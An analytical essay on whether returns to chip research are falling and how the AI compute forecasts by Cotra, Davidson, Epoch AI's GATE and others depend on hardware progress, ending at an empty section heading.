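Transistor count is a poor measure of what a developer needs. A chip can have more transistors because they are smaller or because the chip is bigger. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, gained most of its extra transistors over the H100 by using more silicon. Burg and Ausubel's *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that growth in transistor counts combines these two effects, and studies density instead.

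The measured returns are much lower when output is measured in other ways. The next table assumes that research effort grows by 6.8% a year in every case, the average from 1971 to 2014. The growth rates for energy efficiency, density and cost come from the trends and company plans discussed earlier.

| Measure of progress | Growth per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 41% | 5.1 |
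| Computation per joule since 2000 | 29% | 3.8 |
| Efficiency of GPUs used for training, 2010–2024 | 28% | 3.6 |
| Energy efficiency of TSMC's processes, planned for 2025–2029 | 12–16% | about 2 |
| Logic density in imec's plans to 2038 | 10% | 1.4 |
| Transistors per dollar since 2011 | none | 0 or less |

(A two-year doubling is 41% a year with annual compounding and 35% with continuous compounding. The returns use continuous rates.)

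These figures are rough, because effort has probably not grown at the same pace in every period. If the industry's research spending grows faster than 6.8% a year during the 2020s, the returns on TSMC's and imec's plans will be even lower. The order is still informative, with returns highest for packing more transistors onto a chip and lowest for making each one cheaper. Improvements in chip design explain why whole GPUs have gained efficiency faster than TSMC expects its processes to improve. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel likewise thinks that transistors are approaching the physical limits of shrinking but that fears of stagnating computing power are premature.

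A physical limit can also make it look as if ideas are getting harder to find. Computation per joule improved more slowly after 2000 because leakage stopped designers from lowering the voltage freely, and more research didn't restore the old pace. In the basic research equation, this slowdown appears as lower returns to research, although the cause was a physical limit on one part of the transistor.

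### How should spending be deflated?

Engineers' pay tends to rise with pay in the rest of the economy, so the same research costs more each year even if it doesn't get harder. Dividing spending by wages removes this effect. *Eroom's law strikes again*, an essay on rising research costs in semiconductors, attributes only a small part of the fall in research productivity to rising pay, and most of the rest to diminishing returns on an already very complex technology.

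The choice of deflator changes the estimate only modestly. If pay rose 1% a year faster than prices, effort in constant dollars would have grown by 7.8% a year instead of 6.8%, and returns would be 4.4 instead of 5.1. The wage series may also overstate the growth in effort. More people go to college than in 1971, so the average graduate may be less exceptional, and graduates' average income would then have risen less than the pay of a researcher of constant talent. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of wages and got similar results.

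*GATE* makes a much larger adjustment. It cites Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, who used GPU data from 2006 to 2022 to estimate returns of 5.2 (range 4.3 to 7.1). *GATE* then assumes that doubling research spending increases research labour by only 27%, which lowers the returns on spending to about 1.8.

A discount this large may suit a sudden surge in spending, when companies compete for the same few engineers, but it seems too large for growth over decades. The 18-fold rise in the Moore's law study is already a rise in spending, adjusted only for pay, and returns were still about 5.

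### Later estimates

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, also use returns of 5 for hardware, but they take the figure from the Moore's law study, so it isn't independent support. They find no sign that returns have worsened, which is some evidence against a rapid rise in β. It is weaker evidence against a ceiling, because with the simpler ceiling term, chips at less than 1% of the ceiling would show almost no slowdown.

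A more serious problem is that dividing one growth rate by another gives λ/β only if growth is steady. If growth is slowing, research effort isn't rising fast enough to offset new ideas getting harder to find, and the division gives too high a figure. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reviews several ways of estimating returns and finds that this shortcut probably overstates them substantially for computer chess. Its own estimate for chess software, the field with the best data, is 0.825. Even careful methods can leave wide uncertainty. For programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems, the 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9.

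The Moore's law study partly avoids this problem because transistor counts grew at a fairly steady rate. But chipmakers also benefit from research that isn't in their budgets, such as university work in materials science. If that research produced much of the progress, the return on the industry's own spending is below 5. So for transistor counts, 5 looks more like the upper end of a plausible range than the middle. For energy efficiency, 2 to 4 seems a better guide.

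### What the industry spends

*GATE* estimates that the world spends about $100 billion a year on hardware research. It starts from the 2022 budgets of a few leading companies: Intel ($17.5 billion), TSMC ($5.5 billion), Nvidia ($5.3 billion), AMD ($5 billion) and ASML ($3.4 billion). It assumes that about 100 companies do significant research and that each company's spending is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second-largest budget is half of Intel's, the third-largest is a third, and so on.

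On that pattern, the top five companies would spend $40 billion, which is reasonably close to the $37 billion these five spent, although the list leaves out large companies such as Samsung. *GATE* allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, and the budgets date from before most of the AI boom.

If the research budget starts at $100 billion a year, sustaining two-year doublings for ten more years would require it to grow to $200 billion a year with returns of 5, or about $570 billion with returns of 2. The industry could plausibly afford $200 billion, but $570 billion is more than half of what companies now spend each year on AI chips and data centres. With returns of 1, the budget would reach $3.2 trillion a year, which no industry could pay.

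Factories cost far more than research. TSMC's budget for plants and equipment in 2026 is about eleven times what it spent on research in 2022. This spending isn't research effort in the equation, but it raises the price of each wafer and can cancel out the benefit of smaller transistors:

**Cost per transistor = cost of a wafer / working transistors on the wafer**

Imec's plans imply that logic will become about 22% denser between the N2 and A14 generations. If the price of a wafer rises by more than that, and the same share of transistors work, each working transistor will cost more. A chip design takes up 6% less area on TSMC's A13 process than on A14, so a 7% rise in the wafer price would more than cancel the saving.

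The cost per transistor has risen since the 28-nanometre process of 2011, and by the 3-nanometre process it had returned to about its 2005 level, according to figures that Asterisk reports from International Business Strategies. The figures come from one consultancy and don't cover TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

New chip generations still arrive at fairly regular intervals, about every two and a half years in imec's plans, so most of the slowdown is in how much density improves with each generation. Each one is only 1.2 to 1.4 times as dense as the last, whereas Moore's law would require about 2.4 times over the same interval.

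### The conditions for falling returns in 2026

Research spending has probably not stopped growing. TSMC expects its sales to rise 44% in 2026, and chip companies rarely cut research when demand is that strong. The research equation suggests that even if the industry froze its research budgets, chips would be only about 15% less efficient after four years than if budgets had kept growing. The effect would be much larger in the 2030s.

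Chips aren't close to the ceiling on the central estimate either, since Rubin has reached less than 1% of it. On the more pessimistic estimate, which puts the ceiling at 40 times the H100, Rubin is at 3 to 4%. In that case, *GATE*'s ceiling term would have reduced growth by about an eighth at most. Within the chip, though, supply voltage has barely fallen in years, and on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking.

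The cost per transistor, by contrast, seems to have stopped falling long ago. But AI chips have kept getting cheaper per operation, because designers have gotten more operations out of each transistor.

The biggest of these gains, such as those from lower precision, can happen only once and are running out. Better packaging and memory can still help for some years. After that, designers would need new ways to do more with each transistor, or manufacturers would have to make transistors cheaper again.

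## Which AI forecasts assume that hardware returns hold up?

Forecasts that run past 2030 depend on better chips much more than forecasts that end in 2030. Until then, developers can scale up training runs mainly by spending more. Spending can't grow several-fold a year for decades, so the longer forecasts depend on chips or software continuing to improve after spending levels off.

The long-range forecasts measure hardware in FLOP per dollar, because they ask how much computation people can afford. They multiply it by two other quantities:

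**Effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency**

Software efficiency measures how much algorithmic improvements reduce the computation needed for the same result. If a new algorithm needs half as many operations, effective compute doubles. Because effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency, doubling spending makes up for halving FLOP per dollar. A forecast is therefore sensitive to hardware returns only if spending and software can't easily make up for a hardware shortfall.

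### Cotra's price trend

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when someone could afford it. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and eventually stop falling. The forecast extended a past trend without accounting for how much chipmakers would have to spend on research to sustain it.

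Hardware matters a great deal in this forecast because spending soon levels off. According to Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow by only 3% a year after it reached about $200 billion, while software efficiency and FLOP per dollar would each double every 2.5 years. Once spending slows, better hardware provides almost half of the growth in effective compute. Effective compute then grows tenfold in about four years, compared with seven and a half years without better chips.

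Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts the cost of a cluster for the largest training run of 2030 at about $200 billion, so developers may reach Cotra's plateau by then. Performance per dollar has recently improved faster than Cotra assumed. It has risen 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, though most of that gain came from one change of chip generation.

Later models have replaced the fixed price trend with equations for hardware research but kept Cotra's training requirement. Epoch AI uses it for the central estimate in *GATE*, which is 10^36.5 effective FLOP to train an AI that can do every economically useful task.

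### Davidson's feedback loop

In 2023, Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, in which AI helps with the research that improves AI. The model's median estimate is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. With Cotra's distribution of training requirements, the model's median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's forecast.

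Davidson fitted the hardware equation to past data and found that FLOP per dollar doubles about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Cumulative spending includes everything the industry has ever spent on research, so it rises slowly even when annual spending booms. Davidson assumes that cumulative spending grows 5% a year at first. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors recognize its potential, and annual research spending begins to grow 17% a year.

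| Time after the boom begins | Gain in FLOP per dollar without the boom | With the boom |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.5× | 5.3× |
| 10 years | 12× | 67× |

(These figures follow from Davidson's growth rates and returns of 5, ignoring any help from AI.) The model also includes a delay between hardware research and the production of new chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade factories or build new ones. It caps research spending at 1% of world output, currently about $1.1 trillion a year, which is eleven times *GATE*'s estimate of what the industry spends. It also caps FLOP per dollar, and Epoch AI later used the same procedure to calculate the cap in *GATE*.

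AI speeds up hardware research mostly in the last five years before full automation. The median doubling time for FLOP per dollar is 3.1 years ten years before full automation, 2.7 years five years before, 1.2 years two years before and 0.3 years one year before. The last figure is hard to believe if each improvement needs a new factory, since *GATE* cites a survey in which chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. Improvements that fast would have to come from designs that existing factories can make.

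Hardware returns are not among the seven parameters that Davidson found most important for the speed of takeoff. The training requirement ranks first, the penalty for running many research projects in parallel ranks third, and software returns rank fourth. The penalty also affects hardware research.

That ranking is weak evidence that low hardware returns would do little harm. Davidson varied each parameter between a conservative and an aggressive value, so a parameter with a narrow range couldn't change the result much. If the range for hardware returns was 4.3 to 7.1, as *GATE* reports, the test didn't include returns of 2, which is about what TSMC's plans for energy efficiency imply. The ranking also covers only the speed of takeoff, and low returns might delay the start of takeoff. Davidson acknowledges that poor returns to hardware and software research could keep AI from reaching even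 the early stages of automation by 2060.

### The research equation in GATE

*GATE* uses the research equation described earlier, with efficiency measured in FLOP per dollar and the exponent β written as φ_H. By default, φ_H is 0.0769, so after FLOP per dollar rises tenfold, the same research spending would make it grow 16% more slowly. The exponent on research spending, λ_H, is 0.14, so doubling that spending raises the growth rate by only 10%.

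The model's current documentation gives a different result. Epoch AI keeps λ_H at 0.14 but lists the ratio λ_H/φ_H directly, at 5.2. That implies a φ_H of about 0.027, roughly a third of the value in the paper, where the ratio is only 1.8. Both versions start with hardware improving by 27.5% a year, which is again a doubling every 2.5 years. They differ in what it costs to continue at that rate:

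| | Paper | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run returns (λ_H/φ_H) | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Growth in research spending needed | 15% a year | 5.3% a year |
| Research budget after 20 years, from $100 billion | $2 trillion a year | $290 billion a year |

The calculation ignores Davidson's budget cap of 1% of today's world output. With the paper's values, the required budget would be well above that cap. The choice between the two sets of values therefore matters a lot for forecasts to 2045, even though both fit the present growth rate equally well.

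### Where GATE's ceiling comes from

The ceiling is 10^23 FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware, and it comes from the CMOS estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu. *GATE* starts from their central figure, rounded to 5×10^15 FLOP/J, and assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A dollar then buys 3.6×10^8 joules:

**5×10^15 FLOP/J × 3.6×10^8 J per dollar ≈ 10^24 FLOP per dollar**

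Spreading this over ten years of use gives 10^23 FLOP a year. The starting point is an H100 at about $40,000, which provides roughly 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar. Chips can therefore improve 100,000-fold in the model, although the CMOS estimate allows only a 207-fold gain in energy efficiency. The rest comes from three other assumptions:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of CMOS at equal precision | 207 |
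| A 4-bit ceiling compared with a 16-bit starting point | 16 |
| Electricity at 1 cent instead of 10 | 10 |
| Chips so cheap that electricity is the only cost | 5 |

These multiply to about 170,000, and rounding in the paper brings the total down to 100,000.

The factor of 16 looks like a mistake. The paper converts the CMOS estimate to 16 bits, getting 3×10^14 FLOP/J, but then uses the 4-bit figure in the calculation. With the 16-bit figure, the ceiling would be about 10^22, or about 10^21 if electricity also stayed at 10 cents. The lower value is the bottom of the range that Epoch AI considers plausible, and it is a reasonable central case for anyone who doesn't expect training to move to 4 bits or electricity to become much cheaper.

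The last factor depends more on economics than on physics. It assumes manufacturers can make chips for almost nothing, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. The price of silicon could stop FLOP per dollar from rising long before energy does.

*GATE* uses the CMOS estimate a second time, to limit how much computing the world can do in a year. It multiplies the 4-bit efficiency by 1% of the energy the Earth radiates annually, which gives about 2×10^38 FLOP. This heat-based limit is too high to affect any forecast for the next few decades.

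### What a lower ceiling does

The next table shows how far FLOP per dollar would rise from its 2025 level with *GATE*'s ceiling term. It assumes that research spending grows just fast enough to raise FLOP per dollar by 27.5% a year if there were no ceiling. The last column replaces *GATE*'s term with the one for an ordinary S-shaped (logistic) curve.

| Ceiling, FLOP per year per dollar | Gain by 2030 | Gain by 2045 | Gain by 2045, S-shaped curve |
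|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 3.5× | 44× | 197× |
| 10^22 | 3.6× | 63× | 239× |
| 10^23 (default) | 3.7× | 79× | 244× |
| 10^25 | 3.7× | 106× | 245× |
| None | 4.0× | 245× | 245× |

Lowering the ceiling a hundredfold, from 10^23 to 10^21, removes 5% of the hardware gain by 2030 and 44% by 2045. The choice of formula matters more than the height of the ceiling. An S-shaped curve with the lowest ceiling in the table allows more progress by 2045 than *GATE*'s term with the highest.

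In the full model, spending also depends on how good the hardware is. A single planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other investment, and can buy more chips if chips improve less. *GATE* predicts that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model came out, and that economic growth would rise to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of 3% a year.

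Epoch AI lists the returns to hardware and software research among the model's most important parameters, along with the two that determine how much computation automation requires. Yet according to the model's announcement, even with modest returns to both kinds of research, the world could afford enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Both can be true if lower returns make automation more expensive but still affordable.

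*GATE*'s defaults show how much this depends on software. Full automation takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP, but letting a model compute for longer when it runs can replace a factor of about 300 in training. That leaves 10^34. Better software could reduce the number of physical operations by up to another 10,000-fold, to 10^30. Dividing by FLOP per dollar gives the cost of enough chips to finish the training in one year at full speed:

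| Chips | Cost with 2025 software | Cost with software at its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 level | $10,000 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Ceiling of 10^21 | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| Ceiling of 10^23 | $100 billion | $10 million |

If software stopped improving, nobody could afford the run without much better chips. Depending on how far chips could improve, it would then cost 0.1% or 9% of world output, which is about $110 trillion a year. If software reached its limit, chips from 2025 would be good enough. These costs exclude the computing needed to run the trained AI, which could be much larger, and the premium for buying so many chips at once. The software limit is highly speculative, and the paper considers gains from 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

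### Objections to GATE

The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, praises *GATE* for including physical limits and doesn't dispute the hardware ceiling. Golub's only real disagreement is with treating AI workers as labour that can be accumulated, because algorithms and specialised equipment are the things that accumulate. Golub suggests that later work let the relationship between people and AI change over time, because AI could move from routine tasks to supervising others. Golub also asks for a clearer account of the trade-off between training and running a model. The factor of 300 comes from that trade-off, so an error there could matter as much as a large change in the hardware ceiling.

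Golub also asks how much the conclusions would change if today's exponential trends are the early part of S-shaped curves, as some readers will suspect. For hardware, an S-shaped curve would mean faster progress over the next twenty years than *GATE* assumes, because *GATE*'s ceiling term is already more pessimistic.

Golub also wants taxes, subsidies and other distortions added to the planner's decisions, which could change hardware research considerably. A company that develops a better chip captures only part of the benefit, so private firms may spend less on research than a planner would. *GATE* has an optional setting that reduces research investment for this reason, but by default the planner takes the full benefit into account.

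Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Real investors have shown no sign of doing that, so the model probably overstates how readily spending would make up for smaller improvements in chips.

### When software and hardware research reinforce each other

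Hardware returns matter most in models where AI improves both chips and software. Better chips and algorithms make it possible to run more AI researchers, who then improve chips and algorithms further. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models loops of this kind with hardware returns of 5.

A simplified version shows why that number is so important. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when effective compute rises by 1%. It is roughly the share of research that AI does. If r_S and r_H are the long-run returns to software and hardware research, the loop multiplies the growth that would have happened anyway by:

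**1 / (1 − s × (r_S + r_H))**

When s × (r_S + r_H) reaches 1, the loop keeps accelerating growth even if nobody spends more. The next table uses *GATE*'s software returns of 1.25.

| Hardware returns | Growth multiplied by, if s is 10% | Share s at which the loop sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 2.8 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 0 | 1.1 | 80% |

To sustain the loop, AI would have to do about a sixth of the research if hardware returns were 5.2, and four-fifths if there were no hardware progress. If software returns were only 0.825, the estimate for computer chess, software alone could not sustain the loop even if AI did all the research. In that case, with hardware returns of 2, AI would have to do 35% of the research.

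The formula leaves out chip manufacturing time and the laboratories and machines that hardware research requires. In the Open Philanthropy study, Davidson makes what he calls a "wild guess" that unlimited AI researchers with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research by a factor of about 100, whereas the simple formula puts no limit on the speedup.

The hardware part of the loop would also run out. A 207-fold gain is fewer than eight doublings of energy efficiency, and Forethought's figure of two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm is fewer than seven. *GATE*'s default limit for software allows about thirteen doublings. High hardware returns could therefore start an acceleration that CMOS couldn't sustain for long. After that, growth would have to come from software, more chips or a different kind of switch.

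### Why spending matters more until 2030

*AI in 2030* forecasts training runs 1,000 times larger than those of 2025. Over five years, chips that become 28 to 40% more energy-efficient each year contribute a factor of 3.4 to 5.4, which is 18 to 24% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Performance per dollar, growing 49% a year, would contribute a factor of 7.3, or 29%. Most of the remaining growth must come from buying more chips and using them for longer.

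More research money also takes a long time to produce better chips. With *GATE*'s default λ_H, doubling the world's hardware research budget at the start of 2025 would raise FLOP per dollar in 2030 by about 15%. Doubling the budget for chips buys as much compute as doubling FLOP per dollar would, so a developer in a hurry gains far more from buying chips than from waiting for research to improve them.

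Spending has already grown faster than these models projected. Davidson expected world spending on computing for AI to double about every three years once investors recognised AI's potential. *GATE* starts from about $200 billion in 2024. About two years later, companies spend roughly five times as much, close to $1 trillion a year, on AI chips and data centres.

*GATE* may also overestimate the cost of rapid growth. With its default settings, adding as much computing in one year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price. In 2025 the world's stock of AI chips tripled, yet performance per dollar kept rising.

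The next table ranks the forecasts by how much their conclusions depend on hardware returns, from most to least.

| Forecast | Hardware assumption | Ceiling | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint software and hardware loop (simplified) | Returns of 5.2 | None in the formula; 207-fold if CMOS remains | Whether AI must do 16% or 80% of research for the loop to sustain itself |
| Cotra (2020) | Price halves every 2.5 years | Price eventually stops falling | Almost half of growth after spending levels off |
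| *GATE* (2025) | Returns of 1.8 or 5.2; 27.5% a year at first | 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar | Cost and timing of automation, mostly after 2030 |
| Davidson (2023) | Returns of about 5 | Yes, by the same method as *GATE* | Start of takeoff, probably more than its speed |
| *AI in 2030* (2025) | Recent trends continue | Too distant to matter | About a fifth to a quarter of growth in the largest run |

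## What would change if hardware research yielded much less?

If AI chips stopped improving at the end of 2026, a developer on a fixed budget could carry out a 2030 training run only about a fifth as large as the trend would allow. That would set the largest runs back by little more than a year. The loss would be much greater in the 2030s, when developers can no longer make up for poor chips by spending several times more each year.

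### Three scenarios to 2030

The table compares the trend with two slower cases from 2026 to 2030. In the "Halves" case, each doubling takes twice as long, so price-performance grows 22% a year instead of 49%, and energy efficiency grows 13 to 18% a year instead of 28 to 40%. TSMC's planned processes alone would improve energy efficiency by 12 to 16% a year, so this case is roughly what would happen to efficiency if chip designers added no gains of their own.

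| Scenario | Gain in FLOP per dollar | Size of run on the same budget | Gain in FLOP/J | Power for the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 4.9× | 100% | 2.7–3.8× | 1× |
| Improvement halves | 2.2× | 45% | 1.6–2.0× | 1.6–2.0× |
| Improvement stops | none | 20% | none | 2.7–3.8× |

The cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying that by 1.49 for better price-performance gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in training compute. Without better chips, compute would grow only 3.5-fold a year, through higher spending. At that rate, a developer would make up a 4.9-fold shortfall in about 15 months, or a 2.2-fold shortfall in six or seven months if chip improvement halved rather than stopped.

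The losses in the table don't multiply. If chips stop improving in both price and efficiency, each operation in 2030 would take 2.7 to 3.8 times as much power as on the trend, but the developer could afford only a fifth as many operations, so its run would draw 54 to 78% of the power that the trend case requires. A complete stall would therefore make money scarcer relative to power. Power would become the tighter limit if chips kept getting cheaper without getting more efficient.

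The stall looks expensive but not prohibitive for the industry as a whole. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, and a GB200 gave 1.76 times as much performance per dollar, so the chips would have cost about $240 billion at the end of 2025. If performance per dollar then grew 49% a year for four years, they would cost $48 billion.

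Chips make up less than half of the cluster's cost. A comment under Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a LessWrong forum post, cites an industry estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt of data centre, including $22 billion for Nvidia's GPUs. At that ratio, the whole cluster would cost around $540 billion at 2025 prices, more than half of what all companies now spend on AI chips and data centres in a year.

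Lower chip prices could make up for some of this loss without any research, because buyers pay Nvidia far more than its chips cost to make. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 gives 2.3 times as much. Google pays close to production cost for its own chips, which probably explains much of the difference. Estimates in the same discussion suggest that thinner margins could save from about a quarter to 60% of the cost of a data centre. A 60% saving would make computing 2.5 times cheaper, but margins can be cut like this only once.

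### The 6-gigawatt run without better chips

Epoch AI's forecast of a 6-gigawatt run in 2030 includes a fourfold gain from more efficient chips. Without that gain, the run needs four times as much power:

**6 GW × 4 = 24 GW**

That is about 80% of the total power capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. It is within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 45 gigawatts for a run spread over several regions, but far too much for one campus.

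Colossus 2 has already achieved part of the fourfold gain, needing 1.64 times less power per H100-equivalent than Colossus 1. If efficiency improved no further, the run would need about 15 gigawatts. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong discussion, includes an estimate of $60 billion for the buildings, cooling and power of a 5-gigawatt campus, or $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the extra 9 gigawatts would cost roughly $100 billion, excluding chips. A developer that could get only 6 gigawatts would be limited to a run of about 8×10^28 FLOP.

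Lead time may be a tighter constraint than power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity adds about a year between planning a project and using it. By that estimate, making up for a fivefold loss with more chips would add about eight months. The individual steps take longer than that. A very large power plant takes two to three years, a major upgrade to a chip factory about two, and a new chip factory four to five. A developer that recognised a stall in 2027 might still get a power plant by 2030, but a new chip factory would come too late.

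Epoch AI also expects investors to fund growth in steps, waiting to see what each step earns before funding the next. With longer lead times, its projected date for a trillion-dollar cluster moves from around 2030 to around 2035. That projection assumed OpenAI's computing investment would grow 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's spending has recently grown faster, so the delay may be shorter.

### The electricity floor

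The cost of electricity sets a minimum price for computation. The H100 comparison in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* used 2023 prices and included only the chip's own 700 watts. The next table updates the chip prices and adds a column for the whole facility, which uses about 2.44 watts for every watt that reaches the GPUs. The table keeps the 2023 electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and assumes the chip runs at full power for five years.

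| Chip and year of price | Price | Electricity, chip only | Electricity, whole facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2023 | $30,000 | $3,100 (10% of price) | $7,500 (25%) |
| H100, 2025 | $26,000 | $3,100 (12%) | $7,500 (29%) |
| GB300, 2025 | about $42,000 | $6,100 (15%) | $15,000 (36%) |

The GB300's price follows from its performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data. Each additional cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $1,500 to a GB300's electricity bill over five years.

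A GB300 and its electricity cost about $57,000 in total, of which $15,000 is for electricity. Even if the chip were free, computation could become at most 3.8 times cheaper without better energy efficiency or cheaper power. If computation per dollar spent on chips grew 49% a year, it would increase by that factor in a little over three years.

If energy efficiency stalled, the total cost would fall more slowly than the price of chips. If chips became 4.9 times cheaper per operation by 2030 but no more energy-efficient, the chip cost would fall from $42,000 to about $8,500, while electricity would still cost $15,000. The total would fall by a factor of only 2.4, and electricity would make up nearly two-thirds of it. The total would therefore soon stall too, even if factories kept making silicon cheaper.

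### Why hardware matters more after 2030

Spending on training can't grow 3.5-fold a year for much longer. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a later LessWrong comment, predicts that AI companies will have 5-gigawatt training systems between 2029 and 2031, each using at least $50 billion of computing a year. It predicts that training compute will grow not much faster than price-performance from then on. A $50 billion annual budget growing 3.5-fold a year would exceed the world's annual economic output in just over six years.

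Nesov estimates that training systems will become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, or 3.55-fold a year, mostly through higher spending. If spending then stops growing, the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years with price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year. If price-performance improved half as fast, it would take 45 years.

A complete halt in spending is probably too pessimistic. In the comments, Nesov and another participant agree that investment could plausibly grow roughly 10% a year until 2045 if AI brings no transformative commercial success. The next table assumes 3.5-fold growth before 2030 and 10% annual growth from then on. Sizes are relative to the largest run of 2026.

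| Scenario | Run in 2030 | Run in 2035 | Growth from 2030 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 740× | 8,700× | 12× |
| Improvement halves | 330× | 1,500× | 4.4× |
| Improvement stops | 150× | 240× | 1.6× |

Without better chips, the training run is 5 times smaller than the trend allows in 2030 and 36 times smaller by 2035. Improvements in price-performance account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute before 2030, measured on a logarithmic scale, and about 80% afterwards.

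Slower spending could also slow improvements in chips. One participant in the discussion of Nesov's post argues that if spending on AI chips levels off, chipmakers' research budgets will too, and efficiency gains would fall to nearly zero. Nesov replies that semiconductor research takes many years to improve chips, so spending in the 2020s may still be producing gains in the 2030s. The research equation also suggests a milder slowdown than the participant expects. With constant research effort from 2030 and λ equal to 1, price-performance would rise 5.4-fold in five years if long-run returns are 5, or 4-fold if they are 2, compared with 7.3-fold on the trend.

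### AI progress with slower compute growth

A smaller training run matters only if it produces a weaker model, and the relation between run size and capability is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this relation most directly. It forecasts the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

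The model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates over the period, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

**Growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute**

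If compute growth halves, the growth of time horizons halves too, because developers lose experiments as well as larger training runs.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The relation between compute and horizon was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale over about four orders of magnitude. With the algorithms held fixed, ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The line flattened somewhat at the top, which they partly attribute to the largest Llama models being trained on too little data for their size.

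When the forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the first model with a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model must succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. These delays come entirely from slower spending, because the forecast assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

By the proportional rule, if hardware price-performance did not improve at all before 2030, each doubling of the time horizon would take about 1.3 times as long. After 2030, with spending growing 10% a year, a doubling would take 3.3 times as long as before even if chips kept improving on trend, 5.6 times as long if they improved at half that rate, and 17 times as long if they stopped improving.

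The rule is probably too rigid. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose 6 points a year for models without built-in reasoning and has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout, so a new training method more than doubled the pace of improvement without faster growth in compute. The model also assumes that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute.

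Other refinements either change the estimates less or make the projected slowdown worse. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that algorithmic progress depends on staff as well as compute, halving compute growth slowed the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. When they allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

A participant in the discussion of Nesov's post guesses that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not become obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make good use of the compute they already have.

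The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow sooner, for reasons that have little to do with chips. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the compute for the first phase of training, and perhaps another tenfold beyond that. After those increases, further growth becomes much more expensive.

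Ord also thinks the underlying returns to compute are poor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. If compute grew 5.2-fold a year, that would take a little over eight years. If spending grew 10% a year, it would take 28 years with chips improving on trend and about 145 with no better chips. A small fall in error can still make a model much more useful, so these times don't directly show how quickly capabilities would improve.

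*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* is more optimistic. It puts annual gains at threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware. Together, these would multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stayed at a fixed share of the economy. Without the hardware gain, a tenfold increase would take 2.1 years, a modest slowdown.

The disagreement is mostly about whether algorithms can keep improving when compute grows slowly. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, 1.4-fold annual growth in compute would support only about 1.25-fold annual growth from algorithms. A combined tenfold gain would then take around four years. If spending stayed flat and chips stopped improving, progress in that model would eventually stop.

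### Could algorithms or AI-designed chips make up the loss?

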